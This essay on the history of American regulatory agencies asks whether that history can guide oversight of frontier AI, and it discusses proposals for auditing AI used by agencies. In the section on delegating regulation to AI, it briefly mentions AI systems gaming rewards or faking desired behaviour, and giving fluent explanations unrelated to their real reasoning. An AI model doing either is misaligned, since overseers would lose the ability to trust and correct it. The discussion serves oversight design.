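# Whether the history of regulatory agencies is a guide to overseeing frontier AI

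## How American agencies gained power and how checks followed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, and governments are deciding how closely to supervise those companies. Many people who advise on this look to the history of American regulatory agencies. Since 1887, the United States has repeatedly responded to new technologies and economic crises by giving officials large powers over private business, and has constrained those officials through courts, procedures, disclosure duties and congressional oversight. Scholars disagree about what happened in that history and whether it is a guide to overseeing frontier AI.

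Lawmakers have struggled even to define frontier models. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review, cites a projection that the price of a training run of that size would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. As prices fell, more and more models of that size would have dropped below the bill's fixed cost threshold. The note looks for better designs in the steamboat laws of 1838 to 1871 and the food laws of 1906. Such historical arguments are now common in writing on AI.

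The administrative state is the body of agencies that make rules, grant licences, decide cases and enforce law under powers delegated by a legislature. A check is any arrangement that lets someone outside an agency learn of, contest, stop or punish its misuse of power, such as a lawsuit or a right to read the agency's files. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a conflict between the two, called the "capability-accountability trap": a government needs experts to manage complicated technology, but the more expert its decisions become, the less judges, legislators and voters can follow them.

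The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson use the term "narrow corridor" for the condition in which power and restraint stay in balance. Outside the corridor, the state is either too weak to protect people from one another or too strong for anyone to restrain. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) presents a formal model in which an elite builds up the capacity of the state, citizens build up their capacity to organise, and the two contend for power. Either kind of capacity becomes easier to extend once it passes a threshold, so a small early lead can grow into a large one. An elite that starts far ahead ends with a despotic state, as in Prussia, while a society that starts far ahead ends with hardly any state, as in Montenegro. Where the two start out evenly matched, as in Switzerland, each has to keep growing to hold its own against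 the other, and both end up strong. The balanced state even becomes more capable than the despotic one, because rulers without a rival have less reason to invest. This is the basis for the claim that state and society must grow in strength together. But the same increase in state power that can bring a weak state into the corridor can push a balanced one out of it.

Lawyers should be careful about borrowing this theory. Acemoglu told MIT News, in *The permanent struggle for liberty*, that democracy and liberty "don't originate from checks and balances or from clever institutional design" but from people who mobilise and set limits themselves. A Cato Institute review, though critical of the book, likewise says that social power has to keep growing just to hold the state where it is. If so, a right to sue an agency does little until somebody is organised enough to use it, and the history of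 checks has to record who used them as well as when they were introduced.

### Railroads, 1887 to 1913

American officials had discretionary power long before there were railroads. In 1789 Congress provided for wounded veterans' pensions in a single sentence that left the details to the president. *The first two eras of administrative procedure* (Mechanick, 2026), drawing on the legal historian Jerry Mashaw, describes two ways to challenge an official in the courts of that era. An injured person could sue the official personally for damages, and the court would decide the whole matter afresh, without deferring to the government. Or the person could ask for a writ of mandamus, an order to perform a duty, which federal courts granted only where the official had no choice to make. Courts therefore reviewed an official's decision either completely or not at all. As the government took on more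 licensing, regulation and payment of benefits, more of its work fell outside the scope of damages suits and so escaped court review.

The railroads badly strained this system. According to Caputo's history, American track grew from 9,000 to 166,000 miles between 1850 and 1890. In August 1871, a train ran into a standing one at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 passengers. The company had to pay for its negligence, but investigators found that it had broken no existing law. Prices caused more anger than accidents did. Railroads competed on long routes and had local monopolies on short ones, so a farmer might pay more to send grain a short way than a large shipper paid to send it much farther. States set up commissions and passed rate laws, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that they could not regulate traffic that crossed state lines, and Congress acted the next year.

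The Interstate Commerce Act required all railroad charges to be "reasonable and just", banned secret rebates and made companies publish their rates. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which could summon witnesses and demand company papers. According to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, the commission had five members on staggered terms, no more than three of them from one party and none with any financial interest in a railroad. The president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Lawyers came to use the term "independent agency" for a body whose heads the president could, by statute, remove only for stated causes. Congress had made the commission resemble a court, partly to satisfy critics who thought that only courts should decide cases.

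In May 1894 the commission found that freight rates from Chicago and Cincinnati to a group of southern cities were unreasonable. It also set maximum rates from 10 July on, such as 86 cents per hundred pounds of first-class goods from Cincinnati to Atlanta. The railroads ignored the order, the commission sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company*. The commission's lawyers argued that an order merely to be reasonable would amount "only to a moral lecture". In his opinion of May 1897, Justice David Brewer wrote that deciding whether a past charge was reasonable is a judicial act, while prescribing a future charge is a legislative one. Congress can delegate that legislative power, but a grant so large "is never to be implied". Georgia, Illinois and other states had explicitly told their commissions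 to set rates, but Congress had not.

The commission suffered a second defeat in November. Troy, Alabama, had complained that railroads charged more to carry goods there than to Montgomery, which was farther away, and the commission had agreed. The railroads brought new testimony to the federal trial court and won. In *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Alabama Midland Railway Company*, the U.S. Supreme Court approved this procedure. Either side could add evidence in court, and the judge should decide on all of it, treating the commission's findings as correct only until someone rebutted them. A railroad could now say little at the commission's hearing and save its witnesses for the judge. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, thought the ruling went far to make the commission "a useless body for all practical purposes".

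The commission's record in court supports Harlan's view. It won only one appeal in the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*. Its remaining power was mostly to collect information, and the National Archives counts the annual reports that railroads had to file among the law's most successful provisions. Nobody had shown that the commission abused its power. The judges feared what unelected officials might do to property if they could set prices, and they took that power away before there was a record to judge. Brewer's reading had some merit, because requiring a law to grant such power in plain words returns a large question to elected legislators. But Congress took nine years to answer it, and shippers paid the old rates in the meantime.

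The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the Interstate Commerce Commission express power to set maximum rates, and the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 enlarged its powers again. By then the courts' treatment of the commission had become a political crisis. Merrill (2011), in *Article III, Agency Adjudication, and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model*, argues that the Supreme Court improvised a solution by borrowing the relation between an appeals court and a trial court. The agency hears the evidence and makes a record. The reviewing court looks only at that record, and if something is missing, it sends the case back instead of taking testimony itself. The court gives the agency wide latitude on facts but decides questions of law itself. Lawyers call this review on the record, and it stopped railroads from saving their evidence for the judge.

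A dispute over freight rates from New Orleans settled how much protection the arrangement gave. A merchant had paid 25 cents per hundred pounds to send third-class goods to Mobile and 30 cents more to send them on to Montgomery, but a through shipment to Montgomery cost 68 cents. The commission had a rule that a through rate should not exceed the sum of the separate rates along the route. The Louisville and Nashville Railroad complied by raising the Mobile rate from 25 cents to 38, which brought the sum to 68 cents. The commission ordered the railroad to restore the old Mobile rate and lower the through rate.

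The railroad sued and won in the Commerce Court, a new federal court for such cases, which held the order void because no material evidence supported it. The government appealed, claiming that since 1906 the commission's opinion had been final even without evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that claim in 1913. It held that a finding without evidence was "arbitrary and baseless", and that the commission could not fill the gap with facts from its own files, because a company cannot answer evidence it has never seen. The Court then reviewed the record, found substantial though conflicting evidence for the order, and upheld it, saying that courts should not substitute their judgment for that of the body that sets rates. The commission kept its new power, but it had to support its orders with evidence that companies had a chance to answer.

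This was one of several choices the country could have made. Merrill points out that English law kept to the narrower question of whether an official had exceeded the powers granted, and that American judges have consequently had far more influence over policy than judges elsewhere in the common-law world. He also finds that judges at the time were anxious to stay out of administration and thought little about the judicial work passing to agencies, which is the opposite of the modern worry.

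### The New Deal and the Administrative Procedure Act, 1933 to 1946

By 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job. Congress and President Franklin Roosevelt created more than twenty agencies in two years to deal with banks, farm prices, share markets, electricity and much else. They worked on a scale the railroad commission had never attempted. The Social Security system, which Congress added in 1935, used punch cards to register 26 million workers in four months. The most ambitious grant of power was the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which let the president approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, often after trade associations had drafted them. Critics feared that officials and favoured businesses were now writing law with hardly any instruction from Congress, and that one agency could make a rule, prosecute a firm for breaking it and judge the case.

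Within two years, the Supreme Court struck down parts of the Recovery Act in *Panama Refining* and *Schechter Poultry*, both decided in 1935. It held that Congress had given away its lawmaking power without adequate standards, which violated what lawyers call the nondelegation doctrine. On the same day as *Schechter*, the Court decided *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission over policy differences. The Court held that Congress could forbid such dismissals in agencies that did work like a legislature's or a court's, and the decision protected independent agencies until the Court overruled it in June 2026. It restrained the president more than the agencies. In 1937 a committee appointed by Roosevelt complained that the independent commissions had become a "fourth branch" of government. The complaint was fair, because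 voters cannot hold a commissioner to account by changing the president if the president cannot dismiss that commissioner.

The Court's limits on delegation lasted only about two years, as long as they had taken to arrive. After a landslide re-election, Roosevelt proposed in February 1937 to add justices to the Court. The plan failed in Congress, but in the same months the Court began to uphold laws of a kind it had recently struck down, including the statute that created the National Labor Relations Board. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), it upheld wartime price controls that rested on a very broad grant of power. The Court has never formally abandoned the nondelegation doctrine, but the doctrine blocked nothing important for the rest of the New Deal.

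Opponents of the New Deal shifted from constitutional challenges to limits on agency procedure. Republicans and southern Democrats wanted strict rules for agencies and broad review by the courts, which still had many conservative judges. In 1940 they got the Walter-Logan bill through both houses. It would have made most agencies hold public hearings before issuing a rule and let anyone with a substantial interest challenge the rule at once in a federal appeals court in Washington. Roosevelt vetoed the bill that December, and the House failed to override him. The bill's opponents saw it as a plan to tie up the new agencies in litigation, much as the railroads had tied up the Interstate Commerce Commission.

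The fear behind the bill remained after the veto. As early as 1936, when Roosevelt was at the height of his popularity, 45% of respondents in one poll thought that his policies might lead to a dictatorship. A committee under the attorney general was already working on reform. By Mechanick's count it had eight New Dealers and four conservatives, and its majority accepted substantial limits on agencies. The majority thought that courts should catch extreme arbitrariness and stop officials from exceeding their powers, but should not try to ensure that every decision was correct.

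During World War II, liberals and conservatives moved closer to agreement on restraining agencies. The Office of Price Administration rationed more than nine-tenths of consumer goods. It issued one order of 40,000 words on how to butcher beef and another that banned the sale of sliced bread. Liberals who had defended every agency began to see the case for restraint. They also had less reason to fear judges, since Roosevelt had by then appointed so many of them. Conservatives worried that broad review by those same judges might one day obstruct agencies run by their own side. Both parties wanted moderate rules because neither knew who would govern next. In 1946 the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) passed both houses by voice vote with no recorded dissent.

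Most of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 codified what good agencies and courts already did. It distinguished making general rules from deciding particular cases, separated the staff who prosecute a case from those who judge it, and required courts to set aside decisions that were arbitrary or beyond an agency's powers. The main innovation was notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette, and cites the statute that permits it. Anyone may then submit facts and arguments, which the agency must consider before issuing the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Before the Act, agencies had usually consulted whichever firms and experts they chose, and outsiders suspected, often with reason, that the regulated industry had the most influence over both the proposal and the final rule.

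The notice and comment requirement has exceptions. Under the good cause exception, an agency may skip the procedure when it finds it "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", as in an emergency or for a trivial correction. The agency must explain why, and a court may disagree. Statements of policy and interpretations of existing rules, which lawyers now call guidance, don't need a comment period either. Military and foreign affairs functions fall outside the rulemaking procedure, and nuclear and intelligence agencies developed in the following years with much weaker outside scrutiny than the agencies described here.

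The APA came thirteen years after the first New Deal agencies, a long time for officials to hold new powers without a general law on how to use them. Some legal checks already existed. Courts were reviewing agencies on their records, and by 1930 Congress had put the test of arbitrariness into the statute on radio licences. But the country still lacked a default set of rules for all agencies and a right for the public to be heard before a rule took effect.

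### Environmental and safety regulation, 1966 to 1984

From the early 1960s on, Congress asked agencies a different sort of question, such as how much lead in the air endangers health, what risk of cancer a factory may impose, and how a car should protect its passengers. The answers depended on measurement and prediction. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, used computer models of how pollution travels, and their predictions could determine what a company was allowed to build. Outsiders could in principle inspect the models' assumptions, but few judges or members of Congress had the training to do so.

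Conservatives in the 1930s had feared that agencies interfered too much with business. By the 1960s, consumer advocates and environmentalists were objecting that agencies let refineries pollute, and that the government tested nuclear weapons in the open air and drove motorways through city neighbourhoods. They suspected officials of siding with the industries they regulated. They wanted checks that would let citizens push an agency to act as well as restrain it.

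The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 came first, giving anyone the right to request an agency's records without explaining why. It listed the grounds on which the agency could refuse and let the requester challenge a refusal in court. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required agencies to publish the likely environmental effects of a major project, and the alternatives to it, before going ahead. Caputo classes both laws as information-forcing, meaning that they legally require someone to disclose facts that others need in order to object. The railroad commission had used such requirements on companies, and Congress now applied them to the government.

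Courts then changed how they reviewed an agency's record. In 1971 Citizens to Preserve Overton Park challenged the secretary of transportation's approval of an interstate highway through a park in Memphis. The law allowed a road through parkland only if there was no feasible and prudent alternative, and the secretary had not explained why there was none. There had been no hearing like the railroad commission's, so there was no tidy record. The Supreme Court sent the case back and told the lower court to review everything the secretary had before him and decide whether he had weighed the relevant factors or made a "clear error of judgment". The highway was never built through the park, and agencies learned from the case to build a file for almost any decision that somebody might contest.

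In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court strengthened the requirement that agencies give reasons for their decisions. The highway safety agency had ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts. Under President Ronald Reagan, it cancelled the order, arguing that the belts would do little good because drivers could detach them. An insurance company sued, and the Court faulted the agency for not considering a requirement for airbags alone. It held that an agency that changes course must consider the important aspects of the problem and give adequate reasons. Lawyers call this searching form of review "hard look", and *State Farm* showed that it applied to deregulation as much as to regulation.

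A year later, however, the Court gave agencies more room to interpret the law. The EPA had allowed a whole factory to count as one "stationary source" of pollution, so a company could add polluting equipment without a new permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued and lost. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Court told judges to ask first whether Congress had settled the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. Justice John Paul Stevens, the opinion's author, had reportedly told colleagues, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." *Chevron* governed such cases until the Court overruled it in 2024.

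Together, these rulings required agencies to explain their decisions more fully but gave them more room to interpret the law. To keep procedural requirements from growing, the Court had already forbidden judges in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) to impose steps that the APA does not contain. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), it left most decisions not to enforce a law outside judicial review. Presidents added their own check from 1981, when a White House office began examining the costs and benefits of major rules before agencies could issue them.

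### How long the checks took

The delay between a grant of power and the check on it depends on how one defines the two. This table counts from the statute that gave the power or from the year the main agencies began.

| New power | Abuse feared | Check | Years from power to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad commission, 1887 | Officials setting prices for private property | Supreme Court denies the power to set rates and lets courts retry the facts, 1897 | 10 |
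| Power to set maximum railroad rates, 1906 | Orders without evidence | Review on the record, in use by about 1910 and confirmed in 1913 | 4 to 7 |
| Industrial codes under the Recovery Act, 1933 | Lawmaking by officials and trade groups | Delegation rulings, 1935 | 2 |
| New Deal agencies, 1933–34 | Arbitrary rules; one body as prosecutor and judge | Administrative Procedure Act, 1946 | 12 to 13 |
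| Secretary of transportation's power over roads through parks, 1966 | Officials disregarding limits in the statute | *Overton Park*, 1971 | 5 |
| Car safety standards, 1966 | Changes of policy without good reasons | *State Farm*, 1983 | 17 |
| Air pollution powers of the EPA, 1970 | Secrecy and closeness to industry | Freedom of Information Act, 1966 | Check came 4 years earlier |

Several of these figures would change with a different starting date. Counting from 1956, when the interstate highway programme began, would make the wait for *Overton Park* fifteen years. The figure in the first row could also be zero, because the 1887 statute let courts decide from the start whether to enforce the commission's orders, and the judges of 1897 settled only how far they would use that power. The table omits *Chevron* because that decision relaxed a check.

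The familiar account, in which agencies gain power first and are restrained later, fits only some of the cases. It fits the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) well, but the early railroad commission was so heavily restrained by 1897 that it had to gain power afterwards. The Freedom of Information Act was already in force when the EPA opened. If a country restrained a new agency as heavily as the railroad commission was in 1897, the agency could probably do little more than write reports. If it waited as long as the United States did before passing the APA in 1946, officials would work for more than a decade before any general procedure applied to them.

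The people who used the checks also changed. In 1897 railroads used them against a commission that farmers and merchants had asked for, and in 1940 the Walter-Logan bill drew its strongest support from business and the organised bar. Citizens' groups did not regularly take agencies to court until the third period, when they won some cases, as in Memphis, and lost others, as in *Chevron*. Acemoglu and Robinson's picture of a society that grows stronger alongside the state fits the 1970s much better than the 1890s, when the courts strengthened the best-organised firms in the country against everybody else.

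Technology explains less of this history than a list of crises and statutes suggests. Caputo emphasizes technology but says that decades of farmers' agitation helped bring about the railroad commission, and that coalition politics helped bring about the New Deal agencies. Caputo's stated aim is to identify a pattern rather than to explain each case in full. Different cases would also give different lags. Drug regulation, for example, came to require firms to prove their products safe and get approval before selling them.

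### What the checks did

Historians and lawyers disagree about whether these legal checks restrained agencies, made them respectable or mainly got in their way. Daniel Ernst, in *Tocqueville's Nightmare* (2014), studies the years from 1900 to 1940 and finds that lawyers and judges, notably Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, made administration acceptable to Americans. Courts deferred to agencies that heard both sides and based their decisions on evidence. On his account, by the time Congress debated the Walter-Logan bill, agencies had already adopted much of the discipline that its sponsors said was missing. Ernst sees legitimacy as the main result of the checks and treats it as an achievement.

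Mashaw's *Creating the Administrative Constitution* (2012) finds a good deal of law inside federal agencies in the century before 1887, when courts left many official decisions alone. Without a court order, the federal board that inspected steamboats in the mid-nineteenth century published reasons for its rules, set aside time at its annual meeting for petitioners, and consulted professors about rust on safety valves. Pressure from Congress for reports had encouraged record-keeping and caution across the government. The steamboat board's existence also contradicts the claim, repeated by the National Archives, that railroads were the first industry under federal regulation. If Mashaw is right, a history based on court cases misses much of what kept officials in line, and anyone who designs a new agency should care as much about its internal routines as about who may sue it.

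Nicholas Bagley, writing about the period since the 1960s in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), is far less satisfied. Bagley argues that lawyers assume more procedure makes an agency more legitimate and harder for industry to capture, but rarely test either belief. Every added step takes staff and time and gives opponents something to litigate over, and those who can afford to litigate are often the regulated companies. An agency that cannot finish its work loses public respect as surely as one that acts arbitrarily. Caputo gives the example of a recent change to one number in the national limit on fine soot, which took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation, although the statute asks for a "concise" one. Researchers disagree about how typical such cases are. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), examined decades of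 federal rules and found that agencies still issued large numbers of them, mostly without great delay. The evidence for paralysis is strongest for large, contested rules, which also matter most.

The argument matters politically because how people remember the origins of these checks affects what they think of them now. *The Origins of the APA* (Rabkin, 2021) starts from a *Harvard Law Review* article from early in the first Trump administration, which treated calls for closer judicial supervision of agencies as a revival of an older "anti-administrativism". Mechanick's account of the 1940s suggests that this comparison is too simple. Some people who wanted strict review hoped to cripple the New Deal, but the New Dealers on the attorney general's committee also wanted review, in a milder form, and Congress largely enacted their version.

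Ernst, Mashaw and Bagley write mostly about different periods, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to, and a single case can support more than one of them. In the New Orleans freight dispute, the government lost its claim that the commission could rule without evidence, which was a real restraint on the commission, but the Supreme Court upheld the commission's order. The merchants had complained in the autumn of 1907 about an increase of 13 cents, and the final ruling came in 1913.

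## The view that administrative law can be adapted to AI

The justices who decided the New Orleans freight case in 1913 could not have set a fair railroad rate themselves, but they could check whether the commission's record supported its order. People who think administrative law can be adapted to AI see this as the main lesson of the history. Earlier regulators also faced technologies that judges and legislators did not understand, and the law let those outsiders check an agency's decisions without knowing as much as the agency did.

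Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, identifies three such devices. The first allocates authority, as the Hepburn Act did for railroad rates. The second requires reasons on a record. The third forces the disclosure of information. In *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Goodrich Transit* (1912), for example, the Supreme Court upheld orders that made carriers keep uniform accounts and file detailed reports.

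*Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that an American court judges an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The Supreme Court repeated in 2020 that an agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. Without that rule, officials could decide first and leave their lawyers to find a justification.

Disclosure usually has to be compulsory too. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal programme for sharing information about cyber threats. Many companies signed up, but few shared anything useful. But it also praises a voluntary system in aviation, where a research centre outside government collects incident reports and circulates them anonymously, so companies risk little by reporting problems.

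Caputo's article is mainly about agencies that use AI, rather than agencies that regulate AI companies. By spring 2026, federal agencies had reported more than 3,600 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact. The argument is still relevant to frontier AI, because an agency will probably need AI tools to supervise the most capable models, and somebody will have to check that agency.

### Why judges came to check procedure

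Caputo uses the work of Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, to explain the capability-accountability trap. Simon argued that people decide with limited time, information and mental capacity. An agency copes with these limits by dividing the work. At the EPA, scientists model how particles spread while lawyers deal with the statute. A judge with a small staff then has to review the combined result. A nineteenth-century court could decide for itself whether a town had the authority to grant a licence. A modern court cannot redo an atmospheric model, but it can see whether the agency answered its critics. Judges therefore moved from asking whether a decision was right to asking whether the agency had reached it properly.

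This substitution led to the delays and lawsuits that Bagley criticises. Companies aim their comments at the assumptions behind a draft rule, and officials protect themselves by documenting everything. Caputo calls the added time and paperwork a "scrutability tax", where scrutability is how easily outsiders can understand what an agency decided, why, and who was responsible. Each new requirement made some decisions easier to review, but the requirements together made government harder to understand.

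Caputo's example is the slow revision of the fine-soot limit, but the litigation that followed complicates the lesson. Vargas (2026) reports in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* that industry groups and several states sued over the new limit, which lowered the permitted annual average from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. In November 2025, under President Trump, the EPA asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down its own rule, which would have spared the agency a new round of notice and comment. The court refused in June 2026 and upheld the limit. The slow procedure had produced a record strong enough for the rule to survive even after the EPA turned against it.

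The same judges also trimmed some procedure by holding that the EPA can revise a single limit between its five-yearly scientific reviews without repeating the full review. Requiring a full review each time, they reasoned, would stop the agency from responding promptly to new research. Caputo's complaint about accumulated procedure is therefore fair, but the soot case doesn't show that the procedure was wasted.

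### AI as a tool for the public, courts and Congress

Caputo mainly hopes that AI can make government easier to understand. Earlier technologies produced more records, which scarce experts still had to read. Language models can read those records, translate them into plain terms and point out the assumptions that matter. Caputo expects this to help most where officials apply fixed criteria to many cases, such as disability claims. In technical rulemaking, AI can explain the evidence but cannot remove scientific uncertainty. In choices about values, such as how much privacy to give up for security, it should only set out the options. Otherwise officials could present a political choice as a technical result, which Caputo calls "values laundering".

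Caputo imagines a chatbot that explains a proposed rule to the public, with links to the agency's record, and helps people turn their concerns into comments that the agency must address. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *DOCKET* on how well that might work. They collected 42.3 million comments to 44 federal agencies and asked language models to comment on proposals from 558 rulemakings. Only about 18 to 30% of the models' points matched something a real commenter had said. Most models agreed with government commenters the most and labour unions the least, and instructing them to write as union advocates did not remove the gap. About 5% of the models' points opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of human commenters' points.

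A worker who used such a tool might submit a milder objection than they intended. The experiment did not directly test Caputo's chatbot, which would start from what the person wants to say, and its newest model was GPT-5, so current models may do better. The data also suggest that ordinary commenting works better than Caputo implies. Among comments that the researchers linked to provisions newly added to final rules, 26% contained wording the agency adopted directly.

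Agencies could use AI to sort these comments, and some already do. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, proposes that agencies not use a language model where checking its work takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check a model's conclusion that a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check that the rule fits every relevant precedent. Comment summaries may fail this test, because the sure way to find out whether a summary left something out is to read the comments. The essay suggests trying the tools on past rulemakings, where the agency can compare the results with its own analysis. The test matters for Caputo's case, which assumes that checking work generally takes less effort than doing it.

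Judges could question a long record in the same way. *Judge AI* (2026) tested a language model on cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments, and the model followed precedent more accurately than those judges had. The paper leaves open whether that made the model a better judge. A judge who only wants to know what the precedents require could use the model's help without settling that question. The European Union's AI Act, quoted in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), similarly keeps the final decision with a human, and it classes systems that help judges research facts and law as high-risk.

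Congressional staff could ask an AI system which assumptions an agency used in its cost estimate and see how the result changes with a different value for a human life. The system could also alert a member to a disputed reading of a statute years before a lawsuit revealed it. Caputo concedes that none of this helps if legislators don't want to oversee an agency.

### One decision under Caputo's three proposals

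Caputo proposes three legal changes for agencies that use AI. To see how they fit together, suppose Congress creates an office that can order an AI developer to run more safety tests. Developers file safety reports, a language model flags the worrying ones, and an official reads the flagged reports and signs any order.

Before relying on the model, the office compiles a "Model and System Dossier", which becomes part of the record that courts review. The dossier describes what the system does, who can overrule it, what data went into it and how it performed in tests. If, for example, the office tried it on 400 old reports and it flagged 90% of those that experts had found worrying, the dossier would include that result. It also covers attempts to fool the system, such as hiding a bad result in an appendix. It contains a monitoring plan, a log of changes, the name of the responsible official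 and the terms of the supplier's contract. The contract would matter a great deal because the supplier might be one of the companies the office regulates. Caputo wants such contracts to include audit rights, and thinks government may need to build its own systems for core functions.

A year later, the supplier replaces the underlying model. The office runs the 400 reports through the new version, which flags 19% of them, up from 12%, with most of the increase among small developers. If the office had already set a limit of three percentage points, the increase would set off what Caputo calls the "material-model-change trigger". A change could also be material if the totals stayed the same but the system relied on different facts or treated one group worse. After any material change, the office would have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effects.

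The trigger is based on the idea that a new model can change a rule without anyone rewriting the text. Caputo is less clear about how much procedure should follow. The article describes notice and explanation as lighter than full notice and comment, but it also treats a material change as an amendment to the rule, which should go through the APA's ordinary procedure for amendments. An office whose supplier releases a new model every few months might be able to use AI only under the lighter procedure.

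If a small developer receives an order and sues, a judge applying "deference to audit" asks whether the office completed its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification, rather than whether the model was right to flag the report. If the office took these steps, the court presumes that the technical part of the decision was reasonable. A general claim that AI is unreliable would fail, but the developer can still win by proving a specific flaw, such as the absence of any small company from the 400 test reports. The court might then send the matter back to the office while leaving other orders in force. An office that skipped the audit would get no presumption and would face a more sceptical judge.

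The arrangement depends on competent auditors. Caputo suggests audit units inside agencies, a central body for the systems with the greatest effects, and outside review by inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress. Caputo admits that the outside auditors would need more technical capacity. If auditors use AI, their tools need checking too. Practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted to know whether the AI agents helping them reflected current methods of attack and how reliable they were. The study recommends tracking versions of those agents and testing them periodically, which amounts to keeping a second dossier, this one on the auditor's tools.

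### Delegating regulatory work to AI

AI might go beyond flagging reports and help to design the rules. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares this to a legislature that delegates power to an agency. In both cases, the one who delegates knows less than the one who does the work and cannot be sure that they share the same aims. Administrative law has long experience with that problem, and Caputo draws several rules from it:

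- Delegate for a limited purpose, under a clear guiding standard, and keep the gravest choices under close human control.
- Require true reasons and a set procedure, since these can be checked even when the substance is too difficult.
- Let the people affected contribute, and make the system address what they say.
- Accept that relying on greater expertise is sometimes sensible.

The paper applies these rules to three tasks. An AI system could research and propose the threshold at which a company must fully evaluate a new model, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. An AI system could also decide where to send a company's limited red team, the staff who try to make a model misbehave, if it explains its choices and a human approves any large shift. Companies already automate the third task, deciding how much computing power a user's question receives. If access to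 computing power becomes essential to ordinary life, users may need procedural rights like those of people who receive public benefits.

One weakness in the comparison is that the usual ways to control a human agent may not work on an AI system, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out. Financial rewards may not change how it pursues a goal, supervisors may not keep up with its speed, and it is unclear what effect a fine would have on it. Administrative law relies heavily on officials who dislike losing in court and want to keep their jobs. Caputo answers that AI offers other means of control. Correcting a shared AI system changes every later case it handles, whereas overruling one claims examiner hardly affects the next. Training can also shape a system's objectives more directly than a salary shapes an employee's, although Caputo acknowledges that systems sometimes learn to game their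 rewards or fake the desired behaviour.

The requirement to give reasons is harder to transfer to AI. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, reports critics' concern that AI is opaque and cannot take part in democratic reason-giving. A language model can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and a court that accepted it would be accepting the kind of after-the-fact justification that the law forbids. Caputo shares this worry, so the 2026 article puts more weight on testing how a system behaves than on its own explanations. That is sensible, but an error rate doesn't explain to a developer why it lost, which is part of the purpose of giving reasons.

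### Whether three episodes support a prediction

Three episodes from one country are a weak basis for a forecast, especially since each settlement reused parts of the one before. The count of three also depends partly on how the history is divided. Mechanick also counts three systems of federal procedure, but starts at the country's founding and puts the first two before the APA. Caputo even says that the pattern has now broken, because courts and presidents are cutting agencies back without a prior surge in what agencies could do.

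Defenders of the view can reply that they don't need a law of history. They need only show that the devices have let ignorant overseers restrain expert agencies, and that AI could make the devices cheaper to use. Caputo writes that overseers can escape the trap only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what agencies do. If the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the models, the second claim is false, the dossier only adds paperwork, and the proposal fails. Caputo doesn't measure those costs, so this remains a hypothesis, though a few agencies could test it.

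Another problem is selection, because a history of settlements leaves out technologies that never produced one, such as the internet. By 2023, 93% of Americans were online, but agencies had mostly just moved old forms and files onto websites. Caputo blames this failure on accumulated procedure and the businesses that profit from it, such as tax-software companies that lobbied against simpler filing. The same interests could obstruct the reforms Caputo wants for AI.

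The worry that the sample includes only surviving agencies is less serious, since Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and the Recovery Act's industrial codes lasted only two years. The APA also covers both weak and strong agencies. But the long life of these legal devices doesn't prove they worked, because well-funded litigants had their own reasons to keep them.

### Whether overseers can trust tools they cannot verify

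A judge who cannot follow a technical record may also be unable to tell whether an AI summary of it is right. Agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it appears, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The usual formula for correlated votes divides the number of judges by one plus the correlation times the number of other judges. Here that is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Errors overlapped more among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

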